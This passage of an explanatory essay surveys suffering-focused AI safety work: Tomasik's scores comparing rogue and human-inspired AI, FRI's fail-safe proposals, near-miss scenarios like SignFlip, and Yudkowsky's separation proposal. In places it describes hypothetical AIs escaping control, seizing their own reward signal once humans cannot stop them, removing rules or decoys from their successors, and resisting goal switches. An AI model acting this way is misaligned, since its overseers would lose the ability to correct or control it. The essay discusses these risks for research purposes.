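|---|---|---|---|
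| None | −210 | −228.2 | Rogue, by 18.2 |
| Valued simulations score −80, not −100 | −210 | −208.2 | Human-inspired, by 1.8 |
| No unforeseen remedies | −210 | −278.2 | Rogue, by 68.2 |
| The rogue AI wants a smaller universe | −60 | −228.2 | Rogue, by 168.2 |
| Nobody can enlarge the universe | −110 | −158.2 | Rogue, by 48.2 |
| Enlarging the universe is twice as bad for both | −310 | −298.2 | Human-inspired, by 11.8 |

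The rogue AI in the fourth row is what Tomasik called a minimizer, such as the AI that wants to eliminate cancer. A larger universe has more room for cancer, so this AI would try to shrink it. Tomasik suggested changing its physics score from −100 to +50, guessing that expanding the multiverse is twice as easy as shrinking it. He thought minimizers were less common than maximizers but didn't know by how much, and he expected a sophisticated AI to have goals of both kinds. If one rogue AI in ten were a pure minimizer, the average rogue score would be −195. The penalty for valued simulations would then have to fall below 66.8 before the human-inspired AI scored better than the rogue AI, compared with 81.8 if there were no minimizers.

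The last two rows depend on whether anyone can enlarge the universe, which nobody knows, and the answer would affect both columns. If it is impossible, the human-inspired AI looks worse by a larger margin than before. If it is possible and the stakes are a little more than one and a half times what Tomasik guessed, the rogue AI looks worse instead. A reader who agrees with him about empathy, sadism and video games could therefore still reach the opposite conclusion because of this question in physics.

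Tomasik wrote that the analysis had "huge error bars". For example, if the right figure for valued simulations is anywhere between half and double his guess, the human-inspired total is anywhere between −178.2 and −328.2. Uncertainty about this one entry spans 150 units, while the gap between the two AIs is only 18.2, so the sign of the gap is almost no evidence of which AI would be worse.

The list is still useful for showing where two people disagree. Someone who expects our descendants to keep suffering out of their simulations should probably prefer alignment. Someone who thinks people would make little use of new ways to reduce suffering should subtract 50 units from the case for it. In Tomasik's scores, how many minds humans would want to create matters more than whether humans are kind, which the two might keep arguing about without such a list.

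Tomasik gave no number to extortion, or to the possibility, which he raised a few paragraphs later, that partly successful safety work might be more dangerous than either success or complete failure. The suffering from partial success could be larger than any entry in the table.

### Would a rogue AI suffer at all?

Pablo Stafforini's view implies a more basic objection to the whole rogue column, because he thought an uncontrolled AI would probably cause no suffering at all. In *My beliefs*, he answered an earlier version of Tomasik's list of opinions without first looking at Tomasik's answers. He put the chance that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering at 5%. He expected human-controlled AI to cause some suffering and much more happiness. As a classical utilitarian, he could accept the extra suffering and still prefer the human future.

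If Stafforini is right, the rogue AI's total suffering is zero and the human-inspired AI is worse by the full 228.2 units. He attributed the disagreement to Tomasik's view of consciousness, which he described as the view that something counts as suffering roughly to the extent that we decide to care about it.

His objection is strongest against the −20 for subroutines, since a stricter standard could easily exclude a factory robot. It is weaker against the −80 for experiments, because a detailed simulation of an animal's brain is a much better candidate for suffering than a robot's steering software, and a curious AI might run many such simulations. A stricter standard would also shrink the human column. The rogue column would fall to zero only if no simulation can suffer or if a rogue AI would never run the ones that can. The first condition would also remove most of the suffering from the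 human column.

### When did he choose the numbers?

The first version of the essay is dated 14 May 2014 and the last update 3 January 2019, but Tomasik did not date the scores separately. He may have changed them since the first version, because in a passage about brain emulations, which are copies of human brains running as software, he wrote that a first-guess calculation "may tip in favor of a human-inspired AI", while the present scores favor the rogue AI.

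Only a small revision would have been needed. Without the sadists and the two entries for nature, the human-inspired total is −210, the same as the rogue total. This may be a coincidence. Tomasik may also have been remembering his general impression, without ever having added up the columns. The scores probably date from 2014 at the earliest, and some may be several years newer.

Tomasik's stated opinion leaned slightly towards alignment throughout. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that controlled AI seemed "more likely good than bad", and that suffering reducers would quite likely decide the benefits of safety work outweighed the risks. In the version of his beliefs that Stafforini copied, he gave a 65% probability that, after another ten years of thought, he would believe human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering. The later version gives 52% and omits the condition about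 ten more years of thought. He also gave a 53% probability that MIRI reduces suffering in the far future. He described most of the numbers on the list as quick guesses, and the difference in wording makes it hard to say how much he changed his mind.

Still, Tomasik lost confidence in an outcome that had made MIRI attractive to him. He put the chance that humanity's AI, if anyone builds one, will have a design very close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at 5% in the earlier version and 0.5% in the later one. He had written that suffering reducers would have more reason to favour controlled AI if that outcome were likely, but he expected individuals and groups to push for their own goals instead.

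In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding cited Tomasik's 52% estimate as an example of how unsettled the question was. He added that people had debated it at some length without reaching a clear consensus.

### What Tomasik advised

Tomasik could not tell which kind of AI would be worse, so he thought the best thing to do was to research the question. He scored projects out of ten for their value to suffering reducers, giving this research a 10 and work on controlling AI a 4. Under the research's disadvantages he wrote "None", followed by a smiley face. His first step was to decide whether human-controlled AI was desirable, which he expected to take five to ten years. The next steps were to build support for safety among AI developers and to lobby for more funding. He added that the steps could overlap and that the research should continue indefinitely.

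Tomasik wanted suffering reducers to stay in the field while the question was open. They could tell AI researchers about suffering subroutines, which hardly anyone was considering, and look for compromises that gave people with different values more of what they wanted. He himself favoured working mainly on questions specific to suffering and directing donations to AI safety when good opportunities came up. He thought that AI safety already had several times as many brilliant people as the reduction of far-future suffering did, but that supporting it was also "nice" because so many people with other values wanted it.

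He was more confident about brain emulations. Rogue AI was hard to judge partly because it might be a pure minimizer or might not colonize space, but he thought these possibilities were unlikely with copies of human minds, which would have a human mix of goals and would usually want to colonize space. An arms race between emulations would therefore probably cause more suffering than a slower transition in which altruists had some influence. He called safety work on emulations "a safe bet" for suffering reducers, but scored it only 2 out of 10, partly because he thought other kinds of AI would probably come first.

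The other project to get a 10 was making AI fail less badly. Even if we don't know whether alignment is good, we can prefer some failures to others. Tomasik thought that losing control of a minimizer would be far better than losing control of a maximizer. He also suggested simpler goals, which might need fewer suffering subroutines, and looked for ways to stop an escaped AI from colonizing space. FRI developed these ideas into a programme of fail-safe measures two years later.

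It is not always obvious which goals are safer. Suppose one AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and another's is to have at least one on every planet. The second AI seems more modest and would be easier to bargain with, but its goal requires so few resources that it would have plenty left over. It might use them for endless research to check that every planet had its paperclip, and that research could involve suffering. The first AI would have fewer resources to spare for research, but more reason to create new universes.

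Tomasik also thought that if we could reliably stop an AI from colonizing space, we could probably control it in other ways too, so the fail-safe might be as hard to build as the broader controls it was meant to replace. He doubted that most AI scientists would want the fail-safe. He guessed that, if an AI was going to kill everyone, they would at least like it to fill space with life and complicated structures.

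## The Foundational Research Institute's 2016 case for fail-safe AI

Tomasik's scores did not settle whether aligned or unaligned AI would cause more suffering. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (June 2016), Gloor argued that suffering reducers might not need to answer that question. He wrote that FRI had been "too focused" on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. AI safety includes many kinds of work, and some AI disasters would involve far more suffering than others. He therefore proposed identifying the worst outcomes of both aligned and unaligned AI and looking for ways to avoid them. He credited Tomasik with the central idea.

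The earlier made-up example shows why this could help. Suppose its 100 units of suffering under unaligned AI are an average of mild failures, which make up 90% of cases and cause 50 units each, and severe failures, which make up 10% and cause 550 each. Moving one percentage point of probability from severe to mild failures would prevent 5 units of expected suffering, while moving one from unaligned to aligned AI would prevent 0.4. Moving a whole point may be hard because severe failures have a total probability of only 4% (a tenth of unaligned AI's 40%), but moving even a tenth of a point would prevent 0.5 units.

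It is also easier to tell whether fail-safe work helps or harms than whether alignment work does. If aligned AI turns out to be worse than unaligned AI, as in Tomasik's scores, alignment work does harm, but making a severe failure mild still helps. But someone has to work out in advance which failures would be severe.

Gloor argued for such lopsided numbers in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A few very large wars account for most war deaths, and a few very large outbreaks account for most epidemic deaths. He expected future suffering to follow the same pattern, with a few rare scenarios accounting for most of the expected total. This is only an analogy, since there is no record of AI takeovers to check it against.

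### Three kinds of bad outcome

Gloor sorted bad outcomes by how much control the developers had over the AI's goals.

In "controlled AI gone bad", the developers give the AI the goals they intended, but the goals are bad. For instance, they might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some of those people might enjoy watching others suffer.

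In a near miss, careful developers make a mistake. They might build an AI to create human-like beings and keep them in good conditions, but describe the conditions wrongly, leaving the beings miserable. If the AI's goal is also to create as many of these beings as possible, it will fill the universe with them. Like Tomasik, Gloor thought near misses might be worse than uncontrolled AI.

An uncontrolled AI probably has goals unrelated to sentient beings, but it might still simulate evolution on many planets to learn how common aliens are and what they value. These simulations might be detailed enough for the simulated animals to suffer.

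These outcomes call for different remedies. Better technical control would not stop a developer who wants to hand out galaxies without rules. If an AI ignores human values altogether, persuading people to care about animals will not change what it does.

### Why a modest goal might be worse

In Gloor's examples of uncontrolled AI, as in Tomasik's, the suffering comes from the workers and simulations that serve the AI's goal. The amount of suffering therefore depends partly on how much of its resources the AI devotes to them.

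A paperclip maximizer gives up some paperclips for every simulation it runs, but an AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip gives up nothing, because it has no other use for the rest of the universe. The same is true of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, and Tomasik's example of an AI that wants one paperclip on every planet is similar. Gloor, who got the idea from Shulman, concluded that if AI is going to escape control, we should steer away from "paperclip-protector types".

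A simple model, not Gloor's own, shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a maximizer has *R* units of resources and spends *s* of them on research and other side computations. Suppose also that this research lets it make *s*^*a* paperclips from each remaining unit. It then makes (*R* − *s*) × *s*^*a* paperclips, and this number is highest when

*s* = *aR* / (1 + *a*).

If *a* is 0.01, doubling the research yields only 0.7% more paperclips per unit, and the maximizer uses about 1% of its resources on side computations. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the research yields 41% more, and the maximizer uses a third. A paperclip protector could use nearly all its resources on side computations in either case, which is about a hundred times as much as the maximizer in the first case and three times as much in the second. Gloor's argument is therefore strongest if the maximizer soon learns all it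 needs to know about achieving its goal, which seems plausible for making paperclips but less so for complicated goals.

An AI guarding one paperclip could have a use for a whole galaxy. Gloor explained why in November 2016 with the example of an AI that protects the White House. If it is 99.99% sure of success, it can still use more computers to reach 99.991%, and more defences to deal with threats it has not yet noticed. He expected most powerful AIs to behave like chess programs, which look for the best move they can find and do not stop at a fairly good one. The hope that an AI with a small goal would defeat us and then do very little therefore depends on developers deliberately limiting its impact.

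However, an AI with spare resources would not necessarily use them in ways that cause suffering. A paperclip protector might use them to build shields against cosmic rays. Gloor's argument shows that such an AI has more resources available for harmful computations, but estimating how much it would use that way requires a further guess about minds and the AI's methods.

Gloor raised another objection in a footnote, that paperclip protectors may be easier to compromise with. The last galaxy is worth almost nothing to an AI that already has a well-guarded paperclip, so it might let a maximizer use that galaxy in return for a little extra security. Most of the resources would then go into paperclips after all. A suffering reducer with something to offer might likewise persuade it to avoid cruel simulations. But an AI that has taken over everything within reach may have no other powerful agent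 to bargain with.

A well-meaning AI can also cause suffering if it is in a hurry to colonize space. Sotala and Gloor described an AI with classical utilitarian goals that accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. It might use robots that can suffer if they were ready sooner than robots that cannot. In the 2016 report, Gloor suggested that such an AI could avoid most of this suffering if it also gave weight to the wishes of suffering reducers. He guessed that this might reduce the happiness it creates by no more than 15%.

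### What Gloor proposed

Gloor's proposals for controlled AI were mostly things FRI already favoured, such as spreading concern for unusual minds and funding the AI safety project with the best values. He used "fail-safe" for measures meant to prevent the worst near misses and the worst kinds of uncontrolled AI.

One of these was differential progress, which means first solving the problems most likely to cause a terrible near miss. Researchers would compare ways of giving an AI its values, such as writing the goals down explicitly or having the AI work out what people would want on reflection, and ask how bad the result would be if each one failed. Gloor didn't say which of the two would do less harm if it failed. He also left open whether corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering.

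Another proposal was to do safety work on the kinds of AI whose failure would be worst. Gloor's main candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to maximize its reward. DeepMind had recently had success with it, and he thought the first superintelligence might be a reinforcement learner. Such a system might seize control of its own reward signal. A smart one would wait to do so until people could no longer stop it. It would then resemble a paperclip protector, using the universe's resources to keep its reward at the maximum.

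Gloor acknowledged that this recommendation depends on the opportunity-cost argument. It also depends on what kind of AI people build. The leading systems since then have been language models, which companies train partly by reinforcement learning but also on huge amounts of human writing, so it is less clear that they resemble the pure reward-seeker he had in mind.

Gloor thought brain emulations might deserve similar attention. If emulations came first, later AI would probably have a more brain-like design and more human-like values. This could lead to near misses or simply to bad values. All such work had to avoid speeding up AI development.

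The remaining proposals, which Gloor called "graceful fails", are meant to make the outcome less bad if control fails. A simpler, less ambitious backup goal would take over if the AI's main goal failed certain safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the switch would have to happen when it should and at no other time.

This idea is in tension with the opportunity-cost argument, because an AI with an unambitious goal would have galaxies of resources to spare. A safe backup would therefore have to limit the resources or effort the AI used, as well as the ambition of its goal. Sotala and Gloor later suggested giving the AI the task of securing more time for people to solve alignment properly. That task at least has a natural end, though an AI could presumably do a lot of damage before reaching it.

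Dummy goals were for developers who took no safety precautions and did not expect their system to become powerful. These developers would test it on a goal that was easy to program and hard enough to measure progress, but fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Gloor saw that the hard part would be getting such developers to care, since people who think a sudden takeover is impossible have little reason to consider one when choosing a goal.

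### Is avoiding the worst really easier?

Gloor's case for these proposals relies heavily on the claim that avoiding some bad outcomes is easier than achieving one very good outcome. He wrote that a utopia would require the right people to build the first dominant AI, describe good values correctly, get those values into the machine, and perhaps solve deep problems about how it should make decisions. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time. Suffering reducers can accept many of the other outcomes, including some that most people would consider disasters.

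In September 2016, in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, David Althaus and Gloor compared creating a happy future without vast suffering to hitting a bullseye. They thought it would be easier to steer away from whole classes of bad futures. But they also warned that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen, which makes avoidance look harder. Each route to astronomical suffering may be improbable, but an indifferent AI would only have to find one of them worthwhile.

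If there are ten independent routes to the worst outcomes, each with a 5% chance, the probability of at least one occurring is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Closing five routes lowers it to about 23%. That would be a major achievement, but guaranteeing safety would require closing all ten, which is another long list of things that must go right. Avoiding the worst outcomes is easier if one safeguard closes many routes at once, as a reliable limit on an AI's use of resources might, but it is much less clear that it's easier if each route needs its own safeguard.

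Tobias Baumann was also cautious in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. He thought preventing particular bad outcomes was somewhat more tractable than alignment, but didn't know by how much. The main difficulty might be guaranteeing anything about how an advanced AI will behave. If so, guaranteeing that it won't cause torture could be nearly as hard as guaranteeing that it will behave well in general. Tomasik had made the same point about stopping an AI from colonizing space.

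In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Baumann described the practical problems. An AI would normally have an incentive to remove any rule that got in the way of its goals. If the rule held, the AI would look for the closest thing it was still free to do. For alignment this is a serious defect, because the substitute may be no nearer to what people want. Baumann hoped it would matter less for a rule against causing suffering, since the substitute only has to involve less suffering. But such a rule also needs some way of recognizing suffering, and nobody has a technical definition of it.

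The case for neglectedness seems stronger to me than the case for ease, and it doesn't depend on it.

Few people worked on the problem in 2016, so even modest efforts might find something useful. Baumann expected few people to work on it in the future too, because companies have a commercial reason to make AI do what its users want but little reason to pay for precautions against astronomical suffering.

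Althaus and Gloor also made the case less dependent on pessimism. They accepted that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, if we count extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally important. But they thought some people were too confident about this. Notable effective altruists had privately told them the ratio of happiness to suffering might be a million to one, which they thought far too high given how little anyone knows.

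The institute conceded that if the people or machines in charge care about both happiness and suffering, there will be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. Someone who gives suffering only a little extra weight might therefore still prefer to work towards utopia. The institute's reply depends on two claims, that preventing the worst outcomes could be easier and that it had received less attention.

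### Superintelligence as a cause and as a cure

The 2016 report was mainly about suffering that AI might cause. In 2017 Sotala and Gloor also considered suffering that might occur without a superintelligence to prevent it. Sotala had previously worked for MIRI, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

Their argument for a cure begins with competition. Most minds might one day be brain emulations that work constantly, and nobody knows whether happy workers would be the most productive. If anxious ones were more productive, employers who refused to use them might go out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expected emulations to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor pointed out that this would be true only if economic pressure happened to favor well-being. Like Tomasik, they also worried about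 sadists with advanced technology.

A superintelligence with good values could stop all this if it became a singleton. Bostrom had considered other ways a singleton could form, such as a world government, but Sotala and Gloor thought these were unlikely to happen soon. In their view, a future without powerful AI is not automatically safe, because civilization might drift into terrible conditions that nobody chose.

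The same power makes superintelligence a possible cause of suffering. Sotala and Gloor suggested that an AI might build workers that feel bad more often than good. In the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. Fear might be far more useful than play in workers built to obey.

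An AI that tried to learn human values could also learn the wrong ones. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" sexual dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like that could preserve pain for reasons that later generations would find absurd.

Despite these dangers, the paper's first recommendation was general alignment research. Sotala and Gloor reasoned that astronomical suffering would go against most people's values, so an AI with human values should try to prevent it. They were much more favourable to alignment research than the 2016 report, which had set the general question aside.

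The premise is most convincing for suffering that nobody wants or benefits from, and weaker for suffering that is a side effect of something people like. Sotala and Gloor cited an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, though few people wanted the animals to suffer. They also discussed Ben West's more hopeful reading, that people are "not evil, just lazy" and would give up cruel methods once kinder ones became cheaper. A superintelligence could make kinder methods very cheap. But as they noted, it might still be more efficient to fill games with sentient characters, a scenario close to the largest entry in Tomasik's estimate for human-inspired AI.

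Sotala and Gloor kept the fail-safe proposals as a supplement to alignment, but warned that one of them, giving an AI a backup goal, could increase suffering. The obvious backup goal for a suffering reducer to choose is reducing suffering, which could make the AI vulnerable to extortion if several superintelligences existed. The others could threaten to create suffering in order to control it, and so could have a reason to build the means to carry out the threat.

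Suffering-focused researchers also took up Yudkowsky's proposal for keeping AI designs far from disastrous ones. If a machine contains a complete description of what humans value, a small error could make it pursue the exact opposite, so Yudkowsky suggested never giving it the complete description. Withholding it would also make the machine less useful to anyone who wanted to know what to threaten. The proposal is a more specific version of the differential progress that Gloor had recommended in 2016.

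### What happened to the proposals

Researchers did some further theoretical work on both backup goals and dummy goals. Caspar Oesterheld, who had contributed ideas to Gloor's report, wrote a paper on how an AI could fall back on a second, more cautious goal. Baumann cited the paper and suggested writing the main and backup goals into a single set of instructions, so that the AI would have no reason to resist the switch. Researchers would still need a test for whether the main goal had failed.

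Baumann's version of dummy goals was a "benign test environment", in which an escaped AI would at least not create astronomical suffering. He suggested designing the tests so that the AI would not need to model other minds, since it might mistreat detailed models or use what it learned for extortion. But an environment simple enough to be safe may be too simple to test an advanced system. He warned that many, and possibly all, of his suggestions might prove infeasible.

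Gloor lost faith in most of the report's 2016 proposals. In a comment under Baumann's introduction, he described most of them as "inapplicable and way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. The comment is evidently his, since the writer calls the proposals "ideas I suggested". He now preferred research on bargaining and threats, and using AI for a few decisive tasks without first giving it a full account of human values. He also favoured surrogate goals, which give an AI something harmless to care about so that anyone threatening it will target that instead of people.

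He did not say which of the old ideas he was rejecting, but he probably meant the more mechanical proposals, such as backup and dummy goals. His new list is still a form of differential progress, since he wanted to advance some parts of alignment ahead of others. His preference for limited tasks also fits his earlier advice to look for ways of specifying values that fail less badly.

Researchers later ran experiments on making failures less harmful. In *Plan B*, Stastny (2025) described work at CLR on training language models to do less damage if they turn out to be misaligned. Stastny was "very uncertain" about which properties a misaligned AI should have. One candidate was diminishing returns on resources, the feature that had led Gloor to warn against paperclip protectors.

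## The near-miss argument that partial alignment could be worst

For someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, partial success at alignment may be worse than none, because an AI that has almost learned what people value might fill the universe with creatures that can suffer instead of with paperclips. Gloor listed such near misses as one of three kinds of bad outcome in 2016, but the idea is several years older.

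### From a minefield to near misses

By May 2012 a game developer had posted a draft on LessWrong called *The AI design space near the FAI* (FAI means "friendly AI"). It compared designs close to a friendly AI to a minefield. The developer found it hard to think of a flaw in an AI's friendliness that would not be horrific, unless the flaw broke the AI altogether. Even with much simpler software, programmers mostly run the program, see what goes wrong and try to fix it.

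The draft also argued that an AI nobody had tried to make friendly might be less dangerous than people feared. Evolution had no friendliness, yet it produced humans, who spend a little of their wealth protecting whales and endangered species.

A commenter reduced the argument to three steps. AIs that are almost friendly can be much worse for humanity than random AIs that just kill us. Because of human error, we will almost certainly build one or the other, even if we think we have a good design. So it isn't obvious that working towards friendly AI helps. Another reader objected that we aren't competent enough to get so close, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills us.

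The draft was not specifically about suffering. In one of its examples, an AI that loves mankind releases a virus that makes everyone intensely happy until they die. Most people would find this appalling, but it involves hardly any suffering. For suffering-focused researchers, the argument is relevant only if some near misses would cause more suffering than a completely unaligned AI.

In 2014, David Althaus wrote an explanation of near misses. Tomasik, who had left them out of his 2014 tally, later wrote an essay about them for his website, Reducing Suffering. The essay mentions online comments he saw "during 2017-2018", so he must have written at least part of it in 2018 or later.

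### A flipped sign and a universe of troubled minds

Tomasik called his first example SignFlip. Suppose an AI contains a function *V* that perfectly describes human values, giving higher scores to outcomes people would prefer. Its makers tell it to maximize *V*, but a cosmic ray hits the computer and reverses the sign, so the AI maximizes −*V*. It then uses its complete knowledge of what people value to bring about the exact opposite in every galaxy it can reach.

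Tomasik agreed that a superintelligent machine would realize that nobody wanted this, but pointed out that it could understand what people meant without caring about it.

He hoped that SignFlip was unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would correct errors caused by cosmic rays. He worried slightly more about human mistakes, because he had occasionally lost a minus sign in college physics problems, but independent teams could check each other's work.

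A sign error is dangerous because, unlike most errors, it doesn't stop the machine from working. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explained the difference with a GPS device, which will probably not work at all if you connect its wires wrongly but will guide you efficiently to the wrong place if you type in the wrong address.

Something like SignFlip has already happened on a small scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk cited a case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximize them instead. Tomasik's example came from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked whether an email about Podesta's account was genuine. A colleague meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers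 got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

In Tomasik's second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik found this prospect terrifying, though he expected a much lower density of suffering than in SignFlip because the AI would not be trying to cause it.

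In both examples, persuading people to care about more kinds of beings can be harmful. If humanity comes to care about insects, an AI with its sign flipped will torment insects too. In MisconfiguredMinds, animals may take less computing power to simulate than people. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so if the computing power needed is proportional to the number of neurons, a computer could run about 28 cows in place of one human. Many animal advocates think a cow matters more than one twenty-eighth as much as a human. By their standards, a universe of miserable cows would contain more suffering than a universe of miserable people. Tomasik offered this only as a crude illustration, but it was an awkward conclusion for someone who had spent years promoting concern for animals and artificial minds.

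People's concern for animals can already cause harm in a similar way. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, so traders trap animals to sell to these buyers. Tomasik presumed that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he wasn't sure this would hold for a powerful AI that was almost aligned.

No single moral view would be safest to give an AI, either. Classical utilitarianism and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, have the same worst outcome, a universe with as much suffering as possible and no happiness, so reversing the sign of either goal would be equally disastrous. The safest view in SignFlip is one on which only happiness matters, because its opposite is merely a universe without happiness. But an AI with that view would try to create vast numbers of happy minds, which goes wrong in MisconfiguredMinds, while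 a negative utilitarian AI would not create them.

### Why a little more work might raise the risk

Tomasik compared near-miss risk to the Laffer curve. A government collects no income tax if the rate is zero, and none if the rate is 100%, because nobody has a reason to earn anything. Revenue is highest somewhere in between. Similarly, if nobody did any alignment research and the result was something like a paperclip maximizer, the risk of a near miss would be practically zero. If the research were perfect, there would be no near miss either. In between, the risk rises to a peak and falls again.

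Whether more alignment work reduces the risk of a near miss depends on how much humanity will do anyway. A little more work raises the risk if that amount is below the level at which a near miss is most likely, and lowers it if the amount is above that level. Tomasik did not say which side we are on.

A simple model, not Tomasik's own, shows how this could affect total suffering. Let *h* be the probability that the AI's goals have anything to do with human values, and *b* the probability that, if they do, the AI gets those values right. The probability of a near miss is then

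*h* × (1 − *b*).

Suppose alignment work raises both *h* and *b*. In the invented example near the start, aligned AI led to 60 units of suffering and unaligned AI led to 100. Suppose also that a near miss leads to 1,000.

| *h* and *b* | Aligned | Near miss | Unaligned | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 30% | 9% | 21% | 70% | 285 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 315 |
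| 80% | 64% | 16% | 20% | 218 |
| 95% | 90.25% | 4.75% | 5% | 107 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 |

Near misses are most likely when *h* and *b* are both 50%, and expected suffering is highest just before that. After that peak, more alignment work reduces expected suffering, but *h* and *b* must reach about 96% before it falls below what it would have been if nobody had ever worked on alignment. So someone could wish that the field had never existed and still want to fund it today.

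The result depends heavily on the assumption that a near miss causes 1,000 units of suffering. If it caused only 100, the same as an unaligned AI, expected suffering would fall steadily from 100 to 60 as alignment work progressed. Near misses would still become more common before becoming rarer, but that would be no reason to hesitate to support the work.

Tomasik wasn't convinced that near misses would be worse overall. His curve leaves out every other source of suffering, including the workers and experiments of a paperclip maximizer. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would have no objection to simulating them if doing so taught it something useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient minds than an aligned AI would.

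On the other hand, SignFlip and more realistic scenarios like it might be so terrible that they dominate the comparison even if they are very unlikely. Tomasik didn't think he knew enough to have a firm opinion.

He thought people worried about near misses could probably do more good by promoting research on how to avoid them than by increasing or decreasing the amount of ordinary alignment research. In the simple model, research on avoiding near misses raises *b* without raising *h*, which lowers the risk on either side of the peak.

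### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik also used SignFlip to ask whether an AI should oppose suffering at all. He supposed that, by default, the future will contain only a millionth as much suffering as it could. If that default amount is 1 unit, the worst possible future contains a million. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most 1 unit if it works perfectly, but it creates a million units if its sign flips.

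| Probability of a sign flip | Expected suffering if the AI opposes suffering | Compared with the default of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Better by 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | Better by 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | The same |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Worse by 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Worse by 999 |

On these numbers, if the probability of a sign flip is more than one in a million, the danger outweighs any good an AI that opposed suffering could do. The threshold equals the suffering in the default future divided by the worst possible suffering. If the default future contained a thousandth of the worst possible suffering, the AI would be worth having as long as the chance of a flip was below one in a thousand. If the AI could prevent only half of the default suffering, the threshold would be about half as high.

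People who want to maximize something rare don't have this problem. Most futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number that could exist. If a paperclip maximizer's goal flips and it starts destroying paperclips, hardly any are lost, so even a large chance of a flip would be worth taking. The same is true of happiness, if happiness is rare and nothing else matters. But someone who wants to minimize suffering has little to gain if the AI works as intended and an enormous amount to lose if its goal flips.

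Tomasik called this calculation simplistic, and the millionth was only an illustrative guess. The calculation also compares an AI that opposes suffering with one that is indifferent to it. But most people dislike suffering, so an AI with ordinary human values would oppose it too, and would already be catastrophic if the sign of its values flipped. Giving more weight to suffering might not make that catastrophe much worse, unless it added new victims such as insects. The calculation is therefore more troubling for someone who wants to give an otherwise indifferent AI the goal of reducing suffering, for example as a backup in case its main goal fails.

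This worry is much narrower than a worry about alignment as a whole, because researchers can work on making an AI follow instructions or accept being switched off without giving it a description of suffering. Tomasik still thought it was good for people to care about suffering, especially those who might research such questions, but he was less sure about explicitly writing that concern into an AI.

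### Yudkowsky's remedy

Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) gives his full proposal for keeping AI designs far from disastrous ones. It defines a hyperexistential risk as any AI whose results would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximizes *V* would become such a risk if a sign error made it minimize *V* instead.

He first considered a decoy. The designers could tell the AI that the worst thing, worse than any torture, is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string on it. If the sign of the AI's utility function flipped, it would cover the universe with this paper, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to blackmail the AI would threaten to print the string instead of threatening people.

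Yudkowsky thought this would fail because the AI could work out that nobody would have a reason to make such a piece of paper if the AI's goals didn't mention it. The best way to prevent the paper from existing would therefore be to leave the decoy out when it designed its successor. A possible fix was to choose something harmless that would happen at least once anyway, so that removing the decoy would not prevent it. The AI would also have to care just enough to make a small effort to stop it, because if it cared more, it would neglect everything else.

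He therefore preferred not to give early AIs the full description of human values. They would do limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world that their operators had not approved. If they learned from examples, people would label both death and fates worse than death as "bad". A flipped sign could still kill everyone, but the AI would lack the information to find something worse.

Designers can't keep this kind of distance from every disaster. An AI powerful enough to save the world is inevitably close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34, so designers can only prevent the error. But Yudkowsky thought the very worst outcomes were a much smaller target, because an AI would have to single them out to bring them about, and that it was therefore practical to stay well away from them.

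This safety has drawbacks for suffering reducers. An AI that gives death and torture the same label has no reason to prefer one over the other if it can't avoid both, and it can't seek out suffering to relieve. The tradeoff may be worth it if the one-in-a-million calculation is even roughly right, but suffering reducers would still give up much of what would make an aligned AI attractive to them.

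The remedy also counts against alignment research that tries to teach AIs human values in general. Yudkowsky concluded that early AIs should not try to learn these values, because whatever identifies the best outcomes also identifies the worst. Someone still has to build the separation into real systems, and *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* argued that alignment researchers were best placed to do so because the job requires understanding how these systems work inside. It also held that alignment work arguably makes some s-risks more likely and others less likely.

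### An argument on the EA Forum

In the October 2021 EA Forum post *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, MichaelStJules asked why people who worried about s-risks were confident that AI safety work helped. Such work makes human extinction less likely, but some of the futures in which AI kills everyone might contain very little suffering.

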